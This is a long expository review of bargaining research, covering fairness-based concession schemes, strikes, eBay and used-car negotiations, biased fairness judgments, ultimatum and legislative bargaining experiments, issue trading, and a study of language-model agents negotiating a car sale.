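In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky proposes a way for agents to keep their own ideas of fairness and still avoid getting nothing. An agent may accept less than it considers its fair share, but only if the other side also gets less than the agent considers fair for that side.

His example is a Prisoner's Dilemma that lasts four rounds. Each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose the first agent considers (12, 12) fair, and the second honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair. If the first agent accepted (11, 13), others would learn that they can gain from self-serving ideas of fairness. The first agent can safely accept (10, 11), because the second then gets less than the 12 it would get under the first agent's rule, and both still get more than 8.

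Each agent prepares a series of offers that starts with the deal it considers fair. Each later offer is worse for the agent and slightly worse for the other side, such as (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The agents move down their lists until they find a deal that both accept.

Suppose A and B use this scheme for their $100. For every dollar that A gives up from its $66.67, it requires B to be 10 cents further below the $33.33 that A considers fair for B. B applies the same penalty, starting from its own rule. Writing a and b for the amounts they receive, the two lists meet where

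b = 33.33 − 0.1 · (66.67 − a)

a = 61.80 − 0.1 · (38.20 − b)

The solution gives A $61.26 and B $32.79. They waste $5.95, but without the scheme they would have wasted everything.

Suppose B pretends to believe that an even split is fair. In the second equation, 61.80 and 38.20 both become 50. A now gets $48.15 and B gets $31.48, which is $1.31 less than B got before. A loses more than B does, but B still has no reason to exaggerate its fair share. A also has no reason to relax its standard if it expects to meet exploitative agents, because they would take advantage of it.

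The penalty has to reduce what the other side gets overall. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller offers a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price. If the buyer can get the same offer from another seller, it ends up with all the paperclips it wanted for less money, and the penalty fails.

In a reply to the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested dropping the penalty, so that each agent gets exactly what the other considers fair for it. A would get $61.80 and B $33.33, which is better for both and reaches the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. But B's claim would then have no effect on B's own payoff, so B could leave A with $10 by claiming $90, or threaten to do so. Keeping even a tiny penalty gives B a reason not to. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes Yudkowsky's idea to games with more players, where each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

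The scheme works best when the agents nearly agree. If A insists on its utilitarian share of $99.75 and B on its egalitarian share of $90.49, their lists have no outcome in common and both get nothing. Without a penalty, A would get $9.51 and B would get 25 cents. The scheme also takes each agent's idea of fairness as given, and Yudkowsky assumes that some "magical" solution supplies it.

DiGiovanni objects that some agents would not take part. Suppose B plans to demand $60 and expects A to surrender rather than lose everything. Joining the scheme would give B $32.79, which has a utility of 5.73. Demanding $60 would give B a utility of 7.75 if A surrenders and zero otherwise, so B will stay out if it thinks the chance of surrender is above 74%. B's estimate may be wrong, but the scheme does not correct it.

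B may have a further reason to stay out. Once A knows that B has joined, A no longer risks a total breakdown, so it might demand more than it otherwise would. A could promise not to, but to believe the promise, B would have to know what A would have demanded if B had refused to join. A may find that much harder to prove than an ordinary commitment about what it will do.

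## Why do people fail to reach agreements that would benefit them?

Most failed negotiations fit more than one explanation. A seller who refuses $80 may be bluffing about her costs, honestly think the item is worth more, or find the offer insulting, but researchers can see only that she refused. They have therefore looked for settings where the explanations predict different results. In strikes, for example, hidden profits should affect the wages the two sides finally agree on.

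### Strikes and hidden profits

In the usual model of a strike, the firm knows how much its workforce is worth to it and the union doesn't. The union opens with a high wage demand. A very profitable firm accepts, because a strike would cost it too much. A less profitable firm sits through a strike to show that it can't pay, so longer strikes should end in lower wages.

Cramton and Tracy (2003), in *Unions, Bargaining and Strikes*, work out how long such a strike should last. In the simplest version of their model, a firm whose workforce is worth v to it holds out for a fraction of the new contract's length equal to

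(m − v) / m

Here m is the value at which a firm would only just have accepted the union's first demand. A 100-day strike uses up about 9% of a three-year contract, so it signals that the firm's value is about 9% below m. The wage falls by less than 9% because only the union's share of the surplus shrinks. The rest of the wage matches what the workers could live on during a strike. If the union's share makes up a third of the wage, the wage should be 3% lower.

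McConnell (1987), in *Strikes, Wages and Private Information*, found that wages in American contracts fell by 3% per 100 days of strike. The match with the prediction is weak support, because a different guess about the union's share would have given a different prediction. David Card found no such fall in Canadian contracts. Later studies of Spanish and Canadian data found one only when they allowed for strikes and wages influencing each other.

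Cramton and Tracy doubt that the test can settle much. If only the workers know the lowest wage they would accept, longer strikes should end in higher wages. But wages can also rise during a strike if the firm is selling from stock that will soon run out.

A more direct test is whether strikes are more common when the union faces more uncertainty. Tracy's *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes* measured the union's uncertainty by the volatility of the firm's share price, using major American contract talks from 1973 to 1977. Firms with more volatile shares had more strikes and longer ones. An increase of one standard deviation in volatility added 8 days to an average strike of 50 days. But the link between volatility and disputes disappeared in American data from 1982 to 1989, and in Japan, disputes were less common in industries with more industry-specific uncertainty.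 Volatility also measures what investors don't know, which may include more than what the firm is hiding. An unpredictable future also gives the two sides more room for honest disagreement.

The length of strikes is hard to explain as well. Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three families of models with the general features of strikes in Canada and the United States. Chun, Schaller and Skaperdas (2020), in *Why Are There Strikes?*, review the difficulties with each:

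- In screening models, strikes become too short to matter if the union can revise its demand quickly.
- Signalling models, as Kennan and Wilson showed in 1993, produce strikes of realistic length only with an implausibly high interest rate. At 10% a year, a 50-day delay costs about 1.4% of a deal's value, which proves very little about a firm's profits. (Cramton and Tracy get a higher cost of delay by assuming that the new contract ends on a fixed date, so every day of the strike uses some of it up.)
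- Wars of attrition fit the finding that a strike becomes less likely to end on any given day the longer it has lasted. But these models leave no room for compromise, and most wage disputes end in one.

The right model may depend on what the strike is about. Many American strikes in the 1880s were over whether the employer would recognize a union, which is close to a win-or-lose question. *What Did Unions Do... An Analysis of Canadian Strike Data, 1901-14* found that the screening model performed poorly when the issue was not wages.

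Strikes respond to incentives. In Canadian contracts from 1967 to 1993, strikes lasted 24 days longer on average where the law banned replacement workers, and wage settlements were 4.4% higher. In the United States, Petach (2024), in *Assessing the Political Aspects of Full Employment*, estimates that a one-percentage-point rise in a state's unemployment rate reduces the number of large stoppages by about 14%. These results count against the idea that strikes are simply outbursts of anger. Strikes could still result from mistakes, because negotiators presumably take more care when a mistake would be more expensive.

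Chun and colleagues also ask why a struggling firm doesn't show the union its accounts. Two possible reasons are that accounts show past profits but leave the future uncertain, and that the union may not believe them. During New York City's labour talks with its municipal workers in 1990, the leader of a 12,000-member union local recalled the city's earlier claims of poverty: "On every occasion we were right, and the city was wrong."

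Some strikes may not be bargaining failures between the two sides. Lyon, Kraft and Steinberg, in *The Causes and Consequences of U.S. Teacher Strikes*, studied 772 strikes between 2007 and 2023 and found that they raised teachers' compensation by 8% on average. The money came mainly from new state revenue. If a strike persuades the state to pay, settling without one might have left both the teachers and their district with less.

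### How often do worthwhile sales fail?

Records of individual offers show bargaining in more detail than strike statistics do. On eBay, a seller can invite buyers to offer less than the listed price, and the two can then exchange counteroffers. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, studied these negotiations in more than 25 million listings. About a third ended in immediate agreement, as models without private information predict. The rest ended in a later deal or no deal.

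Private information can explain much of the delay, but not everything that Backus and colleagues found. Buyers and sellers tended to answer a large concession with a large one. They were also especially likely to propose and accept a price halfway between the last two offers, such as $80 when the seller has asked for $100 and the buyer has offered $60. Existing models didn't explain this behavior, and it suggests that people follow rules of good conduct when haggling with strangers.

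Measuring how many of the failed negotiations were wasteful requires estimating what the item was worth to each side. Freyberger and Larsen (2021), in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, inferred these values from offers on eBay. At a minimum, they assumed that people accept and refuse offers rationally, so a buyer who agrees to pay $80 must value the item at $80 or more. This gives a range of possible values. For the median product, 37% of negotiations failed even though the buyer valued the item more than the seller did.

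The 37% figure doesn't show that eBay's users bargain badly, because rational traders with private information might do no better. In the earlier example with evenly spread values, even the best possible procedure lost 44% of the worthwhile sales.

*The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (Larsen 2021) makes the more informative comparison, between the surplus from actual bargaining and the most that any procedure could achieve with the same private information. It studies used cars sold between dealers in the United States. Each car first goes to auction. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder negotiate through the auction house. Larsen used about 270,000 of these sequences to estimate the spread of buyers' and sellers' values, and from that calculated the maximum achievable surplus. The auctions and negotiations together captured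 88% to 96% of it.

Professional dealers therefore come close to the theoretical limit when an auction finds the highest bidder and an intermediary carries the offers. The remaining 4% to 12% could reflect errors or rational play of one of the worse equilibria, and we can't tell which from the offers alone.

### One case file, two fair awards

Lawsuits raise the same difficulty, since a plaintiff who refuses to settle may know something about the accident that the defendant doesn't. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) removed that possibility in the laboratory by giving both students in each of 94 pairs the same case file. The file came from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student in each pair played the plaintiff and the other played the defendant.

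The pairs had 30 minutes to settle, and legal fees mounted while they talked. If they failed, the award was whatever a real judge had decided after reading the same file. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed that award and could earn a small bonus for accuracy. Half of the pairs learned their roles before reading the file and half learned them afterwards:

| | Roles known before reading | Roles known only after reading |
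|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's average guess minus defendant's | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Both groups read the same pages and faced the same costs, so private information about the accident can't explain the difference. Neither can bluffing, because the other side never saw the guesses and the bonus rewarded honest ones. Students who already knew their role apparently gave more weight to the evidence that favoured their side. They then mistook a reasonable offer for an unfair one.

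In a follow-up experiment with 49 pairs, the same researchers asked students in some pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Only 4% of those pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. Warning people about the bias didn't help, since they tended to assume it affected their opponent.

The stakes in these experiments were only a few dollars, but there is also some evidence from real disputes. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked the heads of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own. The districts on the unions' lists paid $711 a year more on average than those on the boards' lists. Where the gap was $1,000, a strike was about 49% more likely than where there was no gap. This evidence is harder to interpret than the experiments, because a bad relationship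 between a union and a board could cause both slanted lists and strikes.

Kiser, Asher and McShane (2008), in *Let's Not Make a Deal*, looked at about 2,000 California lawsuits that went to trial after settlement talks failed. In 61% of them, the plaintiff did no better at trial than the defendant's last offer. In 24%, the defendant did no better than the plaintiff's last demand. These mistakes cost defendants about $1.1 million on average, compared with $43,000 for plaintiffs. The study defines mistakes by the outcome at trial, however. A plaintiff who turns down a modest offer for a small chance of a huge award will usually regret it, even though the gamble may have been a good one when they took it.

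### Which equal split?

Alvin Roth's experiments with lottery tickets, in which players could split either the tickets or the expected money equally, also tested where rival ideas of fairness come from. In *Game-Theoretic Models and the Role of Information in Bargaining* (1979), Roth and Malouf had pairs divide the chances of winning, with a prize of $1.25 for one player and $3.75 for the other. Players who knew only their own prize settled close to 50–50. When both knew both prizes, the deals moved a long way towards giving the player with the smaller prize 75% of the chances, which would equalize their expected winnings.

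According to Nash's theory, the extra information should have made no difference. Each player could only win or lose a fixed prize, so the chance of winning already measured the player's utility, however large the prize was.

Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1981), in *Sociological versus Strategic Factors in Bargaining*, tested whether the player with the smaller prize had simply gained a new bargaining argument. They stated the prizes in chips. Both players knew how many chips each prize contained, but each knew only what their own chips were worth in money. A player could now demand equal expected chips, just as others had demanded equal expected dollars. The players ignored the chips and went back to splitting the tickets about equally.

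An argument about fairness persuaded people only when it appealed to a concern they already shared. Experiments with simple learning agents showed that two rules risk clashing even without human psychology, though which rules bargainers use depends on their psychology, or at least on what they have learned from their society.

### The last few seconds

People often leave agreement until the last moment. In *The Deadline Effect in Bargaining* (1988), Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker analysed several experiments in which pairs had roughly ten minutes to divide lottery tickets. About 40% of the agreements came in the final 30 seconds, and about half of those came in the final five seconds.

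For these players, a late deal was as good as an early one, but by waiting they risked an acceptance arriving too late, or both sides holding out for a concession that never came. Shorter deadlines add to that risk. *Bargaining under Time Pressure from Deadlines* (Karagözoğlu and Kocher, 2019) found that tighter deadlines hardly changed people's opening proposals or the shares they agreed on, but led to more failures to agree. The additional failures came mainly from pairs with strong and conflicting ideas about what each side deserved.

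Any agent that expects the other side to concede near the deadline has a reason to wait. A machine that can answer in a millisecond could wait until even closer to the deadline than a person, though it would be less likely to miss it by replying too slowly.

### Turning down free money

In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a sum of money with a responder, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. *Cultural Differences in Ultimatum Game Experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2004) combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders refused 16% of the offers.

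Refusals vary widely between societies. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, where average offers ranged from 26% to 58%. Among the Machiguenga of Peru, offers averaged 26% and responders refused one of 21. In small camps of Hadza foragers in Tanzania, offers averaged 27% and responders refused 28% of them. In two groups in Papua New Guinea, some people refused even offers of more than half, possibly because accepting a large gift there creates an obligation to repay it.

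The rules of the game and the size of the offers were almost the same for the Machiguenga and the Hadza, so they must have responded differently because of what they had learned to expect or resent. The amount of money at stake also matters. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) raised the sum to be divided in poor Indian villages from 20 rupees to 20,000, far more than most of the players earned in a month. With the largest sum, only one of 24 responders refused, although the offers were low.

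But a dislike of unfairness is not enough to explain refusals. It sets the smallest share that the responder will accept, and a proposer who knew that share could offer exactly that and never lose a deal. A proposer who has to guess may make a low offer because the chance of keeping more is worth the risk of refusal, just as a seller may ask a high price without knowing how much the buyer is willing to pay.

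### Which causes are peculiar to people?

Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, sort failures into those both negotiators wanted, those one negotiator forced on the other, and those neither wanted. From their review of the research, they warn that laboratory exercises push people towards agreement, so failure rates in such experiments are a poor guide to rates outside the laboratory.

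For predicting how other kinds of agent would fare, it is more useful to sort the causes by what an agent must be like to suffer from them:

| Cause of impasse | Which agents would face it? |
|---|---|
| Private information | Any agent that gains by misstating what it knows and can't prove the truth |
| Waiting for the deadline | Any agent for which waiting is cheap and a late concession by the other side is likely |
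| Rival fairness rules | Any two agents that insist on different rules, wherever they learned them |
| Self-serving reading of the evidence | Agents whose beliefs bend towards the side they represent |
| Refusing an unfair offer | Agents that care about fairness, or that profit from being known to refuse |

The explanation in the last row is hard to confirm even in humans. Experimenters usually make the ultimatum game anonymous and play it once, so rejecting an offer can't build a reputation. But responders may be following a habit that serves them well in ordinary life, where people remember who accepts bad offers. An agent without emotions could learn the same habit for the same reason.

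Strike data are similarly ambiguous. Chun and colleagues point out that outsiders have difficulty telling mistaken beliefs from private information. If a union demands a raise that only a thriving firm could afford, and the firm turns out to be struggling, the union may have made a reasonable guess from limited information, or it may have convinced itself that the firm had the money. Either way, the union strikes and lowers its demand as the weeks pass. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to know what an unbiased reader of the same evidence would have believed. Babcock and Loewenstein could approximate this by having half of their students read the file before learning which side they were on.

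## What changes with more parties or more issues?

Rubinstein's model of alternating offers predicts a single split between two agents, but not when a third agent must also consent. Suppose A, B and C are dividing $100. They take turns proposing, a proposal passes only if the other two accept it, and each round of delay reduces the money's value by 10%. Every possible split is an equilibrium outcome, even one that gives nothing to A, who proposes first.

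### Why a third veto removes the unique answer

The argument comes from Avner Shaked. Suppose all three agents expect A to get $10, B $10 and C $80, but A opens by proposing $40 for itself, $10 for B and $50 for C. In response, the agents now expect B to get the whole $100 in the next round. That is worth $90 to B today, so B refuses the $10, and A ends up with nothing.

Offering B more would not help A. Whenever A asks for more than its expected share, less than $100 remains for the other two, so at least one of them is offered less than $50. The agents then expect that agent to get the full $100 in the next round. If the discount factor is at least one half, waiting for the $100 is better than accepting less than $50, so that agent refuses. With only two agents, A can always get B to accept by offering a little more than $90. The proof that the two-agent game has a single equilibrium starts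 from this fact.

The promise to B is credible because A and C gain nothing by refusing when B demands everything, and any proposer who departs from the new plan gets the same treatment as A.

If the agents vote simultaneously, any split is possible at any discount factor, because an agent that expects another to vote no loses nothing by voting no too. *Multiplayer Bargaining with Delayed Agreement* (Carvalho, 2015) uses this to construct equilibria in which the agents agree at any later date, or never. In the equilibrium where they never agree, every proposer demands the whole prize, and every other agent rejects any offer that gives it less than the whole prize.

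These equilibria require the agents to share elaborate expectations about whom to reward. Theorists often rule them out by considering only stationary strategies, in which an agent makes the same offers and accepts the same terms regardless of what happened before. The example then has only one equilibrium, in which A gets $36.90, B gets $33.21 and C gets $29.89. But stationarity is an assumption about how agents behave that the rules of the game don't enforce.

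Several changes to the rules restore a unique prediction without that assumption:

- Agents can leave early. In the procedure from Krishna and Serrano (1996), in *Multilateral Bargaining*, an agent that accepts its share takes it and goes, and the rest keep bargaining.
- The agents settle one share at a time. Herings and Predtetchinski, in *Sequential share bargaining*, show that this gives unique payoffs at any discount factor if the agents also respond in a suitable order.
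- The agents bargain in pairs. In Suh and Wen (2003), in *Multi-Agent Bilateral Bargaining and the Nash Bargaining Solution*, one member of each pair leaves with an agreed share and the other goes on to the next session. The result approaches Nash's solution.
- A refusal hurts only the proposer. In *A Bargaining Game with Proposers in the Hot Seat* (2021), a proposer whose offer fails may drop out with nothing, while the others carry on. Equilibria with delay survive, but each agent's expected payoff is the same in all of them. If the chance of dropping out is 10%, the first of three proposers expects $31.64, the second $33.21 and the third $35.15.

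The designer of a platform for AI agents would choose among such rules. Under the last one, proposing first is a disadvantage, though it is usually an advantage.

### Majority rule

Many groups can act without everyone's consent. *Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) introduced the standard model of bargaining in such groups. A randomly chosen member proposes a division, and the group votes. If a majority accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, the process repeats with a new random draw.

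Suppose three members are dividing $100 by majority vote, and delay does not reduce the money's value. Before a proposer is picked at random, the members are in identical positions, so each expects $33.33. A member will therefore vote for any proposal that gives it at least that much. The proposer needs only one other vote, so it offers $33.33 to one member, keeps $66.67 and leaves the third with nothing. Before the pick, each member has an equal chance of getting $66.67, $33.33 or nothing, which averages to the $33.33 it expected.

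The same reasoning gives the proposer's share in larger groups:

| Members | Majority rule | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 20.0% |
| 101 | 50.5% | 1.0% |

Under majority rule the proposer always keeps more than half, because it gives just under half of the members only an average share each. The excluded members do badly, but the division is Pareto-efficient.

The calculation again assumes stationary strategies. *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining* (Evdokimov, 2026) shows that even under this assumption, expected payoffs may not be unique when different coalitions would produce different amounts. In one example, a member whose participation lowers a coalition's output may prefer to pass when it is its turn to propose. The more often it passes, the more the others can expect to get, so they require larger offers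 to join a coalition, which gives it a stronger reason to pass. Expectations of frequent passing and of rare passing can therefore both prove correct. Evdokimov proves that payoffs are unique if no proposer ever wants to pass and potential partners are substitutes. Partners are substitutes if a proposer does not drop one whose required offer has stayed the same when another comes to require a larger offer.

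If the members know the order of proposers in advance, the results can be more extreme. Agranov, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining*, imagine Alice, Bob and Carol dividing a dollar by majority vote. Alice proposes first, then Bob, then Carol. If all three proposals fail, suppose they get 10, 20 and 30 cents respectively. Carol seems to be in a strong position, but working backwards shows otherwise:

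- In round three, Carol would buy Alice's vote for 10 cents, since Bob's would cost 20, and keep 90.
- In round two, Bob also needs one vote. Carol expects 90 cents from waiting and Alice only 10, so Bob pays Alice 10 cents and leaves Carol with nothing.
- In round one, Carol therefore has nothing to gain by refusing. Alice proposes to keep the whole dollar, and Carol votes for it.

### What proposers get in the laboratory

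Proposers get more than their partners, but by less than the model predicts. *Gamson's Law versus Non-Cooperative Bargaining Theory* (Fréchette, Kagel and Morelli, 2004) describes experiments in which three people divided $30. In theory, the proposer gets $20, or 67%. Proposers actually got just under 50% at first and 55% once they had experience. Among experienced groups, 77% of deals left one member out. In another version, two players controlled 45 votes each and the third only 9. This hardly affected the division, as the theory predicts, because any two players still made a majority.

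In *Nominal Bargaining Power, Selection Protocol and Discounting in Legislative Bargaining*, Frechette, Kagel and Morelli (2003) found that proposers couldn't take two thirds because their partners refused shares as small as one third, although refusing should have gained them nothing. But in *Communication in multilateral bargaining*, Agranov and Tergiman found that proposers got a significantly larger share when committee members could talk freely before the proposal.

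*The determinants of multilateral bargaining* (Baranski and Morton, 2021) pooled the data from every experiment on the majority-rule model through 2018. Most groups agreed without delay, and the most common result was a coalition just large enough to win. But after a failed vote, members retaliated against the proposer and those who had supported the proposal. This contradicts stationarity, the assumption that gives the model its unique prediction. Retaliation may also explain the modest demands, since a proposer who expects it has a reason to ask for less.

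Agranov, Ali and colleagues tested whether people can find weak partners. At the California Institute of Technology, proposers who made a deal with one weak partner asked on average for 77% of the prize in one-round games, 69% in two-round games and just over 50% in three-round games. Students at the University of California, Irvine, did worse. When they sought a single partner in three-round games with a known order, they chose the weak one only 54% of the time, barely above chance.

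Proposers had some reason to make generous offers, because one who demanded everything would usually have lost the vote. Voters often didn't realize how weak their position was, and in the longer games they started to care more about fairness. An AI agent might work out instantly that Alice should get the whole dollar, but it would gain little from this if Carol hadn't worked it out too.

Some legislatures allow other members to amend a proposal before the vote. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) found that allowing amendments led to longer delays and more equal divisions. The theory of this case is still changing. Britz and Gersbach (2026) reanalysed it in *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining* and found equilibria with longer delays and less equal divisions than Baron and Ferejohn had predicted.

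### Holding out

When a deal needs everyone, each party can hold out, withholding consent to get a larger share. Suppose a developer needs three neighbouring plots for a project that would create a surplus of $100, and two plots are useless without the third. It buys them one at a time, pays on the spot, and splits whatever gain is still ahead evenly with each owner. When it reaches the last owner, it can't recover its earlier payments, so the full $100 is at stake and the owner gets $50. That leaves $50 to split with the second owner, who gets $25. The first owner gets half of the remaining $25, and the developer is left with $12.50.

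Every owner therefore wants to sell last, and if they all wait, nobody sells. If the developer must first spend $15 on planning, it won't start the project, although the project would be worth $85 after that cost. The developer can remove the reward for selling last by making each contract void unless all three owners sign, but each owner still has a veto and may use it.

People use the veto that a unanimity rule gives them. In *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg compared majority rule with unanimity in the laboratory. Unanimity caused more delay, partly because more people had to agree and partly because individuals were more likely to reject an offer. In a second experiment, *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014), they found that proposals failed more often in larger groups under both rules. The extra delay from unanimity was no greater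 in large groups than in small ones, although they had expected it to be.

Commitments make it harder to reach unanimous agreement efficiently. In Miettinen and Vanberg's (2023) model, each member can declare a minimum share before every proposal, and the declaration binds with some probability. Under unanimity, there is always an inefficient equilibrium, and efficient ones exist only if the group is small enough and declarations are likely enough to bind. Under any majority rule short of unanimity, every equilibrium is efficient, because a member who commits to a high demand can't block the deal. The proposer can get the vote of someone who demands less.

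Majority rule can also waste surplus by leading members to agree too early. Suppose three members can divide $100 today or $140 tomorrow, with a new proposer picked at random if they wait. Each expects a third of $140, or $46.67, from waiting. Today's proposer can buy one vote for $46.67 and keep $53.33, which is better than waiting, so the group loses $40. Under unanimity the proposer would have to buy two votes and would keep only $6.67, so it waits. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2024) reports support for this theory from an experiment where the future surplus was uncertain.

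Groups seem to recognize the trade-off. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025), groups that chose their own voting rule tended to require fewer votes if deciding was costly and being outvoted did little harm. But a group can choose majority rule only if the losers will abide by the vote. A state or an AI system that can ignore the result still has a veto over anything that requires its cooperation.

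### Trading across issues

Extra parties usually make agreement harder, but extra issues can make it easier. Suppose A and B share a computer and must divide its processing time and its storage. A values all of the processing time at 8 and all of the storage at 2. B values the processing time at 2 and the storage at 8. If they split both resources evenly, each gets 4 + 1 = 5. If A takes the processing time and B takes the storage, each gets 8.

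The trade also satisfies every rule for dividing gains that conflicted in earlier examples. It has the largest product and the largest sum of gains, and it gives both agents equal gains and the same fraction of their maximum of 10. A gives up all of the storage because it cares much less about storage than B does, so the trade doesn't depend on compromise.

People often miss such trades because they assume that the other side wants the opposite of what they want on every issue. Negotiation researchers call this the fixed-pie belief. If A believes that B also cares mostly about processing time, an even split looks like the best fair deal. Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie found in 1990 that most people entered a negotiation exercise with this belief, and that those who corrected it early earned more. The belief can even keep people from noticing that they want the same thing. In a 1996 review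 of such experiments, Thompson and Dennis Hrebec found that two people who wanted the same outcome on an issue failed to notice about half of the time, and about a fifth of the time they settled on something that neither of them wanted.

Simply asking about priorities may not work, because a party can gain by hiding them. Suppose A reports its values honestly, B claims to value both resources at 5, and they choose the efficient deal that seems to give them equal gains. B gets all of the storage and 23% of the processing time. A's gain falls from 8 to 6.15, while B's true gain rises from 8 to 8.46. But if both claim to value the resources equally, splitting both resources evenly looks as good as any other deal, and if they choose that split, each gains only 5 again.

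A can get around this by offering B a choice between packages that are equally good for A. For example, A could offer to take either all of the processing time and no storage, or three quarters of the processing time and all of the storage. Both are worth 8 to A. The first is worth 8 to B and the second only 0.5, so B's choice shows which resource it cares about more without B having to say so. The drawback for A is that an observant B can work out A's priorities from the packages.

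A mediator can also help by writing a single draft and revising it until nobody can suggest an improvement. Suppose the draft starts with an even split of each resource. The mediator asks whether both sides would accept moving 10% of the processing time to A and 10% of the storage to B. Each gains 0.8 and loses 0.2, so both agree. After five such changes, each side's total is 8. Neither side has to reveal its numbers or make a concession. According to Roger Fisher and William Ury, American mediators worked this way at Camp David in 1978, taking Egypt and Israel through 23 drafts in 13 days.

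The procedure reaches the Pareto frontier only if the parties approve every change that helps them. But a party could reject a revision that helps it in the hope that the next one will help it more. The parties then face the original bargaining problem again, on a smaller scale, with each revision.

### Linking many decisions

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem shows that private information limits what a buyer and seller can achieve in a single sale. Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein proved in 2007 that this limit largely disappears if the same agents settle many similar decisions together.

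Suppose A and B must allocate 100 hours on a machine, one hour at a time and without paying each other. Each hour is equally likely to be worth 1 or 3 to A, and the same goes for B. If they treat each hour separately, both always claim it is worth 3, so a coin toss decides who gets it, and each gains an average of 1 per hour. If every hour went to whoever valued it more, with a coin toss for ties, each would average 1.25.

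Jackson and Sonnenschein's solution is a quota. Each agent must label exactly 50 of the hours as worth 3, because that is how many it should have on average. Labeling an hour this way raises the agent's chance of getting it by 50 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 if the hour is really worth 3 and only 0.5 if it isn't. Since the labels are limited, the agent does best to use them honestly, as far as the quota allows.

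The quota forces some errors, since an agent with 100 hours will rarely have exactly 50 valuable ones. On average, it has to mislabel about four hours out of 100, but only about 40 out of 10,000, or 0.4%. The result approaches full efficiency as the number of decisions grows.

This requires strong conditions. The agents' values must be independent of each other and from one decision to the next, and whoever sets the quota must know how often each value occurs. If 80 of A's hours are valuable in a busy month, the quota makes it understate 30 of them. The value of one hour must also not depend on who gets the others, a condition that fails if A needs five hours in a row. The agents must also accept the scheme as a whole, because an agent that has used up its claims would like to leave.

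Dirk Engelmann and Veronika Grimm tested the idea in an experiment published in 2012. Pairs of people voted on a series of choices, and only each person knew how much each choice mattered to them. They overwhelmingly exaggerated when there was no quota, but a quota let them capture nearly all of the possible gains. The experimenters set the odds and told everyone what they were, so the result doesn't show how well a quota would work if it were based on a guess. AI agents that deal with each other thousands of times would make the many decisions that the theorem requires, though their values might well be correlated.

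### Language models that know what the other side wants

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a study from the software company Salesforce, found that revealing priorities was not enough to get language-model agents to make trades across issues. Hidden priorities were therefore not the only obstacle. Two copies of the Qwen3-235B model negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date, model, colour and warranty. Each agent had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, one or both also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

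The table gives average gains in the deals they reached, on a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the agent's ideal deal:

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer and hurt the seller. In their written reasoning, informed agents soon identified the other side's main priorities with more than 70% accuracy, but they then often moved their offers towards those priorities without asking for anything valuable in return. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its preferred option 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the term. Sellers who gave in on the model or the interior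 didn't get a noticeably higher price. The final price depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on how much either side cared about price.

Cosentino and colleagues then required both agents to plan a trade before each offer, naming one thing to give up and one to demand. Each plan made sense on its own, but the two agents' plans conflicted. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller then offered accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Among informed agents, planning brought deals no closer to the Pareto frontier. The share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though with 100 negotiations in each group, that rise could be due to chance.

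The deals wasted fairly little. When both sides were informed, the deals were about 0.05 from the frontier on the same scale. The failed talks wasted more, because a deal that suited both sides was always available. The two sides' permitted ranges overlapped on every term, and each agent's walk-away point was its worst permitted contract.

The agents may have been generous partly because they were told in their instructions that making a deal was important and that any deal above the walk-away point was better than none. DeepSeek-R1, the other model that Cosentino and colleagues tested, also gave away too much as a seller, but was more accommodating than Qwen3 as a buyer. Both models date from 2025 and are well behind current ones, so newer agents may be better at using what they know to make a trade.

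## How well do automated negotiators bargain with one another?

Programs bargained with one another long before language models could do it in words. Early programs exchanged numerical offers, and their designers decided in advance how and when the programs would concede. According to *Agent-based persuasion model with concessions dependent on emotion and time beliefs*, that decision is still the central focus of research on automated negotiation.

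### Rules for conceding

The computer scientists Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin described the monotonic concession protocol in their 1994 book *Rules of Encounter*. In each round, both agents propose a deal at the same time. If either agent is offered at least as much as it asked for, they have a deal. If not, in the next round each agent either repeats its proposal or makes one that the other likes better. If neither concedes, talks end and both get nothing.

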